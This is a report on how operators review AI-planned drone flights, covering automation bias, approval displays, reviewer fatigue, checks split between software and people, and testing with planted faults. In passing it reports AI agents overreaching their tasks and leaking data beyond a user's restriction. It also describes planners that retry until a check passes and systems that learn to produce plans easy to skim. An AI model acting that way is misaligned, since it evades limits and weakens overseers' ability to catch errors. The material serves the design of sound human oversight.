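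These results do not settle the dispute about explanations, but the mast plan suggests how both sides can be right. The explanation "The circle is at 40 m because you asked for 40 m" is true and sounds sensible, and it makes fault A more convincing. An explanation that the 40 m was measured from the takeoff point gives the operator a claim to compare with the hill. An explanation probably helps when it reveals a premise the operator can check, and does harm when it only supplies a reason to agree. This reading fits most of the experiments, but nobody has tested it directly with drone plans.

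The plan summary should show evidence next to the explanation it supports. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a design exercise in which 26 students watched recordings of several drones that explained changes in their behaviour. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or verify them all. One student complained that the necessary information was scattered across the screen. The researchers therefore put the relevant video frames inside the explanation box, so that the operator could see the ball while reading that the drone had found a person.

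To reduce text, they also began showing a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This carries the same risk as other approval by exception, since a drone that misidentifies the ball as a person with high confidence would give no detailed explanation. They recommend leaving operational details out of explanations as well. That is reasonable during a flight with several drones, but it would be a mistake in plan review, because the faults in the mast plans are operational details.

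### Formulas, plain text and code

Engineers sometimes write a robot's instructions as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen always, eventually or within a certain time. A drone's formula might require its height to always stay above 55 m while it circles the mast. Computers can check these formulas precisely, and researchers often describe them as easy for people to understand. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made or relied on this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

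They then ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant looked at 30 positions in capture the flag, played on a grid, along with a set of rules for the blue team's robots. The participant had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could follow the rules or some plan that followed them could lose. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

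Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The format made no significant difference, though they said they preferred the text. They gave more right answers than wrong ones when the rules were sound, but more wrong answers when the rules could lead to a loss. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

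Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they had imagined a single winning plan, instead of looking for one that could lose. An operator reviewing the mast plan could similarly picture the drone safely flying a circle, which the settings allow, without checking where else the same settings could take it, such as into the mast on the way home.

A list of waypoints is easier to judge than these rules, because it describes one flight instead of every flight that the rules permit. The experiment is more relevant to systems like LLM-CRF, in which the operator approves a program. It is a reason not to treat an operator's approval of code as proof that it is safe, even if the operator is an engineer. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from people who had training in a similar logic and judged single sequences of events, which is closer to reviewing one flight. Those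 people did better, but they too had more trouble with cases that broke the rules.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that plain text did help some people. Participants recruited online predicted an automated system's behaviour from different descriptions of it. Those with little computer science experience made about one more correct prediction with text than with a decision tree, while experience improved performance with trees and programs. But predicting what a system will do is easier than finding the one case in which it does something harmful. It would be sensible to give most operators text and pictures, and to keep the code available for those who can read it.

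Siu and colleagues propose two other aids. The first is to show examples of the resulting behaviour beside the rules. A route on a map already does this for an ordinary flight plan. For a program, the software could draw several simulated routes, including one in which something goes wrong. The second is to offer several sets of rules and ask which is valid, since people tend to approve a set shown alone. In the mast example, the system could show both masts named "north" and ask the operator to pick one, which would be hard to do without looking at the map.

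### Highlighting the reason for a warning

Operators also need to notice the one line that matters. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment on this problem, in which participants had to respond when a simulated drone that normally flew itself ran into trouble. In one situation, the drone became unstable in strong wind at high altitude, with a mountain in view. Someone who saw only the camera picture might make the drone climb to avoid the mountain, which would worsen the instability.

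Participants chose the right response more often when the display highlighted the icons for wind and altitude and a voice explained the problem. Short fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!" didn't lead to faster or more accurate responses than a full sentence, though the researchers had expected them to work better. Highlighting each icon as the voice mentioned it slowed people down and didn't improve accuracy.

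Full sentences did no harm in an emergency lasting 17 seconds. Reviewing a plan is less hurried, so that result probably applies here too, and there is little reason to cut a plan summary down to "Alt 40 m, RTH 40 m". The result on highlighting applies less well, because in the experiment the system had already identified the problem. In plan review, the software can calculate that a circle runs below the top of the mast and highlight it, but it can't highlight the wrong mast without some evidence of the mistake. An operator who gets used to highlighting may skip the lines without it. The software should therefore also highlight values that the request left open, whether or not they look wrong.

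### Consequences instead of commands

A command can look harmless and still have a harmful effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that is supposed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into report.csv and asks permission to send the file. The recipient is correct, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can see the problem only by connecting the file with an earlier step.

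Hossain and colleagues designed an approval display around that connection. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and names the exact file and recipient. It then states the combined effect in one sentence, saying that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that sentence, which come from separate software that logs what the agent did and ignores the agent's description. If the evidence is incomplete, the software treats the outcome as unknown instead of safe.

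The researchers tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact command, restriction and log in order of time | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

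Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence raised the hit rate by another 8.3 percentage points, but the study had so few participants that this could be chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. The volunteers also rejected sound requests more often as the displays became richer, so some of the higher hit rate may be due to greater suspicion.

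The consequence display did no better than the plain log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

These requests concerned emails and documents, and half of them were unsafe, a far higher share than would be acceptable from a drone planner. The design still suits flight plans well, because the consequences of a flight are mostly physical and software can calculate them. For example, the consequence of the command "Upload the plan with an altitude of 40 m" might be "The drone will circle 15 m below the top of the mast", and an operator can see what is wrong with that without knowing about altitude references.

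Hossain and colleagues left the words "violation" and "safe" out of their display so that people would have to judge the effect for themselves. A drone summary should leave out "safe" too, because an operator who saw a green tick for clearing the obstacles might conclude that somebody had also checked that it was the right mast. But if the software finds a collision, it should reject the plan instead of just describing the collision.

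### A specimen summary for the mast plan

The following summary is for a correct version of the mast plan. Some details, such as the distances, the camera angle and the return height, are invented. The layout combines ideas from the experiments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The first column after the item's name copies the operator's words. The second shows how the plan settled choices that the request left open. The software fills in this column instead of the planner, using a fixed list of such choices and reading each answer from the locked file. For example, it calculates the circle's height above the takeoff point, above the ground and above sea level, and reports which of these is the 40 m in the request. The last column gives the plan's consequences, calculated from the same file, the company's records and a terrain map.

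| | What the operator asked | What the plan assumes | What the drone will fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | "circle the north mast" | North Mast on site 4. Site 5 also has a North Mast, 1.4 km away. | A circle with a radius of 20 m around the mast on site 4, 310 m north-east of the takeoff point |
| Height | "at 40 m" | 40 m above the ground at the mast | 65 m above the takeoff point, 40 m above the ground at the mast, **10 m above the mast's top** |
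| Photographs | "photograph all sides" | Camera tilted 45° downwards | One photograph every 5 m around the full circle, from waypoint 0 to waypoint 8 |
| Return | "come back" | Return height of 75 m | Straight back at 75 m above the takeoff point, 20 m above the mast's top, then a landing |
| Lost signal | Nothing | Return at once instead of finishing the circle | The same return at 75 m |
| Takeoff point | Nothing | Inside the gate, 200 m above sea level | Takeoff only from this point. Any other point needs a new approval. |
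| Not known | | | Whether the mast has guy wires that cross the circle |

The screen that shows this table should also show the map with a dot for each photograph and the height profile with a line at the top of the mast. The planner's reasoning can stay hidden behind a button. The table has only seven rows because the operator has to read all of them. Settings that don't affect this flight can go in a full list elsewhere.

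With fault A, the height row would show the assumption as 40 m above the takeoff point, and the last column would show the drone 15 m above the ground and 15 m below the top of the mast. With fault C, the photographs row would end at waypoint 6 of 8 and show that the last quarter of the circle has no photographs. With fault B, the target row would show site 5 and a distance of more than a kilometre, but every other row could look normal. The operator would still have to know which site they meant and decide whether site 5 is correct.

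## How to organise and carry out the review

To catch fault B, the operator has to ask which site the mast is on. They are less likely to ask this if they must also work out whether the battery will last, whether the route crosses closed airspace and whether 75 m is high enough for the flight home. Software can answer those questions faster and more reliably, so a company should decide which questions need a person before it trains anyone to review plans.

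### Dividing the checks between software and the operator

A check belongs to software if the answer follows from the plan file, stored data and a fixed rule. It belongs to the operator if the answer depends on what they wanted or on something they know about the site. Several checks on the mast plan need both:

| Question | What software does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Will the battery last, with a reserve? | Calculates it and rejects the plan if the answer is no | Nothing |
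| Does the route respect airspace and height limits? | Compares them and rejects the plan if it breaks one | Nothing |
| Does the route, including the way home, clear the ground and known obstacles? | Calculates the smallest distance and rejects the plan if it is too small | Adds obstacles missing from the data, such as guy wires or a new crane |
| Do the photographs cover every side? | Counts them and marks any gap | Decides whether the gap matters today |
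| Is the circle at the right height? | Calculates the height above the ground and relative to the mast's top | Decides whether they wanted that height |
| Is this the right mast? | Lists masts with similar names | Chooses one |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. It is a position paper and doesn't test this recommendation, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports it, because the human testers caught almost nothing that the software had missed.

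Fault A shows why checking the height requires both software and a human reviewer. If the circle has a radius of 20 m, a rule requiring 10 m of clearance will pass the faulty plan, since the drone never comes that close to the mast and the guy wires aren't in the data. Software can calculate that the drone will fly 15 m below the top of the mast, but it can't determine whether that is a mistake, because an operator looking for a cracked bracket halfway up would want such a flight.

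Each automatic check should have three possible results: pass, fail and unknown. A plan that fails goes back to the planner without taking up the operator's time, and an unknown goes to the operator as a question. The planner should get a limited number of attempts, because one that keeps changing a plan until it passes could satisfy the clearance rule by moving the circle to an easier mast. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a person denies them permission. After two or three failures, the operator should see what went wrong.

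### Which plans reach a person

Some plans need more human attention than others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes a coding tool whose administrators can allow an action, attach a warning, require an extra step or forbid it. A drone company could sort its plans in a similar way. Nobody could approve a plan that breaks a fixed limit. A plan identical to one already approved, with the same drone and takeoff point, would need only a short check for changes at the site. Any new plan would get a full review, and a second reviewer if the drone would fly close to people.

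The company should write and test these rules itself instead of letting each operator choose when to be asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to do more than their task required. Among the first 94 participants, people who had written their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than people who answered prompts during the task. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. People who relied on prompts still approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%.

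A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to relax the rules. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Sixty inspection plans approved in a row could therefore mean either that the planner is excellent or that the operator has stopped reading the plans.

### When more reviews make the outcome less safe

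Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending everything to a person can be less safe than sending only part of it, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The argument rests on a simulation with no human reviewers.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

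r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request C, then gets worse by two percentage points with each request, and never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer would catch 70% of dangerous actions at the fortieth request and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share of actions to send:

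| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A second simulation places one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the system sends only 26% of them, the reviewer catches the malicious action every time until there are about 100 harmless ones. A drone company could have this problem without an attacker, because a morning of routine roof inspections would tire the operator in the same way.

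These numbers can't be used to estimate how many plans a person can review. Turan acknowledges that the harm from sending everything for review follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The loss of two points per request is invented, the reviewer starts out perfect, and the formula doesn't let them recover after a break. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas most drone plans are sound.

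The simulation also leaves out the option of postponing a flight, which most drone companies have. For any single plan, a tired reviewer who catches 20% of faults is still better than no reviewer. The review does harm only by making that person more tired for the next plan. An inspection can usually wait until after lunch or until a colleague is free, so a company can limit the number of reviews per shift without letting any new plan fly unreviewed. It would have to work out the right limit from its own records.

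### How often to ask about one plan

Asking too rarely has a cost of its own, because a mistake in an early step can spoil all the work that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when an AI agent should stop and ask. For each possible stopping point, it adds up the time the user would expect to spend:

expected time = time to confirm + (chance that every step so far is right × time for the rest of the task) + the sum, over every step where the first error could be, of (chance that it is there × time to find it, correct it, redo the spoiled steps and finish the task)

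Software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the stopping points with the lowest total. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They took an average of 229 seconds per task with the stopping points the software picked, against 265 when the agent asked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the extra stops. The extra stops cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late.

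This supports asking about the target first, since the rest of the mast plan depends on it. But the time saved would be small, because software can recompute a circle in seconds, while each step of Zhou and colleagues' agents took 10 or 20 seconds. Their agents were also much less reliable than a usable drone planner would be. The shopping agent was assumed to have an 87.5% chance of getting each step right, and so a 34% chance of completing eight steps without an error. With a better planner, the same model would call for fewer questions.

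It would also ask less often than safety requires, because it counts only time and assumes that a person who looks at a wrong step will recognise the error. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, even though they were looking for mistakes. The main experiment didn't measure missed errors.

### Why rare faults are easy to miss

A good planner creates another difficulty, because operators will find nothing wrong with most plans and may miss the rare faulty one. Psychologists have studied how rarity affects visual search, for example by having people look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

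*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People demanded more evidence before they reported a target, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. The average increase in the evidence they demanded was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find larger increases, so the true figure may be lower. If plan review works the same way, an operator who rarely sees a fault would still notice that a return height of 40 m is odd, but would be more willing to assume there was a good reason for it.

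The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Drone operators get similar feedback, because nearly every plan they approve leads to an uneventful flight. Some of this feedback is false, since a flight with fault C also looks uneventful until somebody examines the photographs.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on tests of 60 people. If this is right, shorter sessions may help operators more than telling them to be suspicious.

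In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, 2% to 5% of the images contained a target when targets were rare. The rate of plan errors in Sautenkov and colleagues' simulated missions was similar, at 2%. But finding a letter or a weapon in a picture is quicker and simpler than comparing a plan with one's intentions, so although the effect probably has the same direction in plan review, its size may differ.

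### Reviewing the mast plan

The following order of review is a proposal based on experiments with some of its parts.

Before opening the preview, the operator writes down where the drone should go, how high it should fly and how long the flight should take. For the mast, the operator might write: "Site 4, about 300 m north-east. Mast top 55 m above takeoff, so circle at about 65 m. Three to four minutes, about 25 photographs." At 5 m/s, the drone needs about two and a half minutes to fly to the mast, circle it and return, and a little under a minute to climb and land.

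A note like this would help with all three faults. Fault A puts the circle at 40 m instead of 65 m. With fault B, the other mast is at least a kilometre away, so the flight takes more than eight minutes. With fault C, the drone takes about 19 photographs instead of 25.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording one's own view first, and the route experiment with airline pilots showed how an early suggestion can shape a person's judgement. But the note is useless if the operator shares the planner's misunderstanding and writes "40 m". The form should therefore ask for facts about the site, such as how far the top of the mast is above the takeoff point, before it asks for a height. An operator in a hurry may also copy the answers from the preview, so the software should keep the preview closed until the operator has saved the note.

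The software then shows the note beside the plan's values, with the largest differences at the top. A computer should make this comparison because the pilots in the simulator missed many wrongly loaded settings. The operator then explains each difference. They may be tempted to change their estimate to fit the plan, for instance by deciding that the drone must be flying slowly if the flight takes eight minutes. Each difference should stay marked as unresolved until the operator has found its cause in the plan or in a record.

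Next, the operator checks the important items against a source other than the planner:

| Item | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Mast and site | The work order and a photograph of the site |
| Height of the mast and the ground | The mast's drawing and a survey |
| Takeoff point | The position that the drone reports while standing there |
| Obstacles | Someone who has visited the site recently |
| Photographs | The inspector's list of parts to cover |
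| Return and lost-signal settings | The company's standard settings |

Aviation has long used such checks. According to SKYbrary's *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2025), a working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommended in 2013 that airlines pay particular attention to cross-verification in their procedures. In the same recommendation, the group called for research into when and why crews don't follow procedures, so even professional crews can't be relied on to carry out every written step.

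An operator who confirmed a mast's height yesterday may tick the box from memory today. They may also remember opening the drawing when they didn't, much like the pilots with the false fire warning. The form can make it harder to answer from memory by asking for the height and the drawing's date instead of a tick, though the operator can still copy the height from the preview. The check will also miss an error in the drawing if the planner took the height from the same source.

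The operator then gives a one-sentence reason for approval. A useful reason is one a colleague can check, such as "The 2024 drawing puts the mast's top 10 m below the circle", rather than "Looks fine". Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions for high-stakes decisions, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Operators can easily get around this step by pasting yesterday's sentence, asking a language model to write one, or making up a sensible reason for a decision they made without one. It is probably best to ask for a reason only when a plan is new, so that giving one doesn't become routine.

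Finally, the operator approves, edits or rejects the plan. These choices should take about the same effort, because an operator who can approve with a click but has to write a paragraph to reject will be tempted to approve when tired. After an edit or rejection, the operator should compare the new plan with the original note, because a note written after seeing a faulty plan would no longer be an independent view.

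The company should also be careful about using these decisions to train the planner. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system trained on tired reviewers' approvals could learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The operator would then have more trouble finding the remaining errors.

### What the usual remedies achieve

Holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced their automation errors in an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Accountability had no significant effect in the simulator experiment with airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

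Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. They found this pattern only by looking back through the results, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Adding a signature box is therefore unlikely to make operators check much more carefully on its own. What the company measures may matter more, because an employer who counts approvals per hour makes operators accountable for speed.

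Telling people that the automation can fail doesn't help much either. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, adds that students in the experiment with gauges and an automatic aid thought, on average, that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still usually followed the aid when it was wrong. Removing the aid would not have been a good solution, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

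Training about automation bias has had mixed results. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, found that neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's display had any effect on professional pilots. After such training, an operator may be better at questioning a height that looks wrong, but no better at noticing that the software never checked the photographs.

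Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override the system. The article probably doesn't apply to an ordinary planner for mast inspections, because it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act leaves most requirements for drones themselves to aviation law.

Seeing an aid fail seems to work better than being warned that it can. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more information before accepting its later diagnoses. They still didn't check everything they needed to, and the researchers concluded that the training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

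The equivalent for drone operators would be practice with faulty plans, which should cover several kinds of fault. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that inserting known targets into a visual search helped people find rare targets, but mainly targets of the same kind. An operator who has practised only on plans with wrong heights may therefore get no better at spotting a plan for the wrong mast.

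Some designs force people to think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one, people had to make their own choice before they saw the computer's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third they had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

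This is the closest experimental support for writing a note before opening the preview. Choosing an ingredient is much easier than checking a flight, and the participants had little at stake, so the benefit for drone operators could be larger or smaller. A company that tries this should expect complaints, and shouldn't treat them as evidence that the note isn't working.

A delay may help if the operator uses it to form their own view. There is less support for delaying the approve button after the preview has appeared, and the operator may not spend that time checking the plan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other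 failed attempts, such as showing people in real time which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at.

Becker and colleagues also report that asking people to pick the item most like the target in every picture did remove the effect of rarity. The effect came back when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Asking a drone operator which line of the plan is most likely to be wrong might therefore get them to read every line, but they could still decide too readily that the line they pick is fine.

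No published experiment appears to have measured whether a checklist helps people reject faulty drone plans. A checklist can remind an operator to look at the return height, but it can't help with a fault it doesn't cover. The crew of the Orlando drone show did their preflight checks, but drones still took off without essential flight-path data.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without the AI system. These are sensible precautions against fatigue and loss of skill, but they too are untested for plan review. An operator who plans one flight a week by hand would at least keep practising the height calculation needed to detect fault A.

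### Adding a second reviewer

A second person should catch some of the faults that the first one misses. If the two work independently and have hit rates h₁ and h₂, their combined hit rate is

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂)

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of faulty plans, about the share of overreaching actions that people refused in the experiment on permission prompts. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of faulty plans, so together they catch 84%.

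Two reviewers catch fewer faulty plans if the same preview misleads both. Suppose the preview completely hides the fault in 30 of 100 faulty plans, and each reviewer finds 60 of the other 70. Each still catches 60% overall. Both miss the visible fault in only one or two plans, but they also miss all 30 hidden faults. Together they catch about 69%, so the second reviewer adds nine percentage points instead of the 24 expected if their misses were independent. Making the hidden faults visible would help more than adding a third reviewer.

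People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will look. If this lowers each person's hit rate from 60% to 37%, the pair catches about as many faulty plans as one careful reviewer would. Two reviewers together also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently rejects 10% of sound plans, and either can stop a flight, the pair will reject 19%.

Experiments give little reason to expect the full 84%. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person teams were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. The 2001 experiment found that automation bias persisted in professional crews. Becker and colleagues report that, in visual search, one study found that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another found that it didn't.

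Two reviewers looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake, so a drone company should have them work separately. The second reviewer should receive the work order and the site records, write their own note, and decide before learning what the first reviewer decided. They should also have no deadline or bonus that depends on the flight going ahead. Reviewing every mast this way is too expensive, but a phone call can still help with fault B. Before approving the plan, the operator can call someone who works at the site and ask where the mast is, without sending them the map.

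## How to test whether the review catches errors

A company that introduces written notes or a second reviewer will want to know whether its operators now catch more faulty plans. Its records probably include the number of approvals, the length of each review and any accidents, but not how many faulty plans operators approved.

### What ordinary records reveal

Suppose 3% of a planner's plans are faulty, slightly more than the 2% in Sautenkov and colleagues' simulated missions. In a batch of 1,000 plans, an operator who rejects only the 30 faulty ones has an approval rate of 97%. An operator who rejects 30 plans at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one faulty plan.

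A very long run of approvals is more informative. At this fault rate, the chance that 300 plans in a row are all sound is about one in 9,000, so an operator who has approved 300 in a row has almost certainly approved a faulty one. A sudden change in the approval rate is also worth investigating, because the planner may have become worse after an update or an operator may have stopped reading the plans.

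Review times are just as ambiguous. An operator who knows the site may notice in ten seconds that the plan has the wrong mast, while another may take ten minutes because of a phone call. But nobody can read a seven-row summary, a map and a height profile in three seconds, so a review that short can't have been thorough.

An accident-free record is weak evidence that the review catches errors, because most flights with faulty plans end safely. Suppose that one in 50 such flights causes an accident, and that operators approve 12 of the year's 30 faulty plans. The chance of a year without an accident is then 78%. With no review, all 30 would fly, and the chance would still be 55%.

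Investigating a failure can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a test flight in which the team's drone left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. One corner of the planned route crossed the geofence, and the pilot hadn't set what the drone should do if that happened. An operator could have caught both problems before takeoff.

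### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

To measure the review itself, a company has to know which plans were faulty. Suppose that operators reject or correct 60% of the faulty plans and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones:

| | Rejected or corrected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faulty plans | 18 (hits) | 12 (misses) |
| 970 sound plans | about 49 (false alarms) | about 921 |

The two rates are:

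hit rate H = hits / all faulty plans = 18 / 30 = 60%

false-alarm rate F = false alarms / all sound plans = 49 / 970 = 5%

Only 18 of the 67 rejections (27%) are justified, mainly because so few plans are faulty. The low percentage does not by itself show that the operators are far too cautious. If the planner improved until only 1% of its plans were faulty, the same operators would be right in just 11% of their rejections.

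Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study baggage screening, separates an operator's ability to tell faulty plans from sound ones from their readiness to reject plans. It assumes that every plan gives the operator some impression that something is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for faulty plans, but some sound plans give a stronger impression than some faulty ones. The operator rejects a plan when the impression exceeds a threshold.

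Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645. In the example, d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9, and c is about 0.7. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell the two kinds of plan apart. The value of c is positive if the operator tends to approve plans and negative if the operator tends to reject them.

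If the same operators lowered their threshold to c = 0 without getting better at recognising faults, they would stop 25 of the 30 faulty plans instead of 18, but they would also reject about 166 sound plans instead of 49. A company that tracked only the hit rate would record a large improvement.

Hossain and colleagues' test of approval displays left open whether the richest display helped volunteers tell unsafe requests from safe ones, because it raised both hits and false alarms. The measure c, calculated from the pooled results, fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, so the volunteers became more suspicious. But d′, calculated from the same results, rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they also seem to have got better at telling the two apart.

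Radiotherapy is a close parallel to drone planning because software now produces treatment plans that a person must check. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five medical physicists to review 20 automatically generated plans. Five of the plans had a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the treatment target, or both. Four physicists noticed the wrong dose in the first ten plans, and three did so in the second ten. None objected to a correct dose.

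The margins were much harder. Two physicists never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three found every error, but they also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. A hit rate of 100% makes z infinite, so researchers adjust it by adding half a miss. With that adjustment, the physicist who flagged 87% has a d′ of about zero.

The faulty plans met their dose goals when measured against their own wrong margins, much as fault A matches the 40 m in the request. In half of the plans, Court and colleagues added "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" to the target's label, but this didn't help. Some false alarms arose because different programs draw the same margin slightly differently. A drone operator who compares heights from two terrain models could reject sound plans for the same reason.

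### How many faulty plans a test needs

A hit rate based on a few faulty plans is very uncertain. The number of faulty plans needed to estimate it to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / e²

For a hit rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 93. At 30 faulty plans a year, the company would need about three years to collect that many. It would also have to discover every fault that its operators missed, which is unrealistic because a flight with fault C can look normal.

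The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because sound plans are plentiful. One year's 970 sound plans would be enough to estimate it to within about 1.4 percentage points, if an expert checks whether each rejected plan was sound.

Even a perfect result can hide a fairly high miss rate. If operators catch all of 30 faulty plans, the highest miss rate m that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

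(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives m = 9.5%. They would have to catch 299 faulty plans without a miss to bring this limit below 1%.

Seeded faults avoid the wait. The company puts known errors into plans that can't fly, so it knows exactly how many its operators missed.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used this method for years because real bombs and guns are extremely rare in luggage. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. It then gives screeners feedback on their response and records their hit rates.

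*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The United States has a similar rule with a secret monthly target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the GAO, the federal government's audit office.

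There is some evidence that planted threats improve screening as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used planted threats detected more threats than those that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging.

The 88% probably overstates how well screeners would find real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with bags. A drone company could make the same mistake by planting an unrealistic error in a flight plan, such as a circle around a mast in the middle of a lake.

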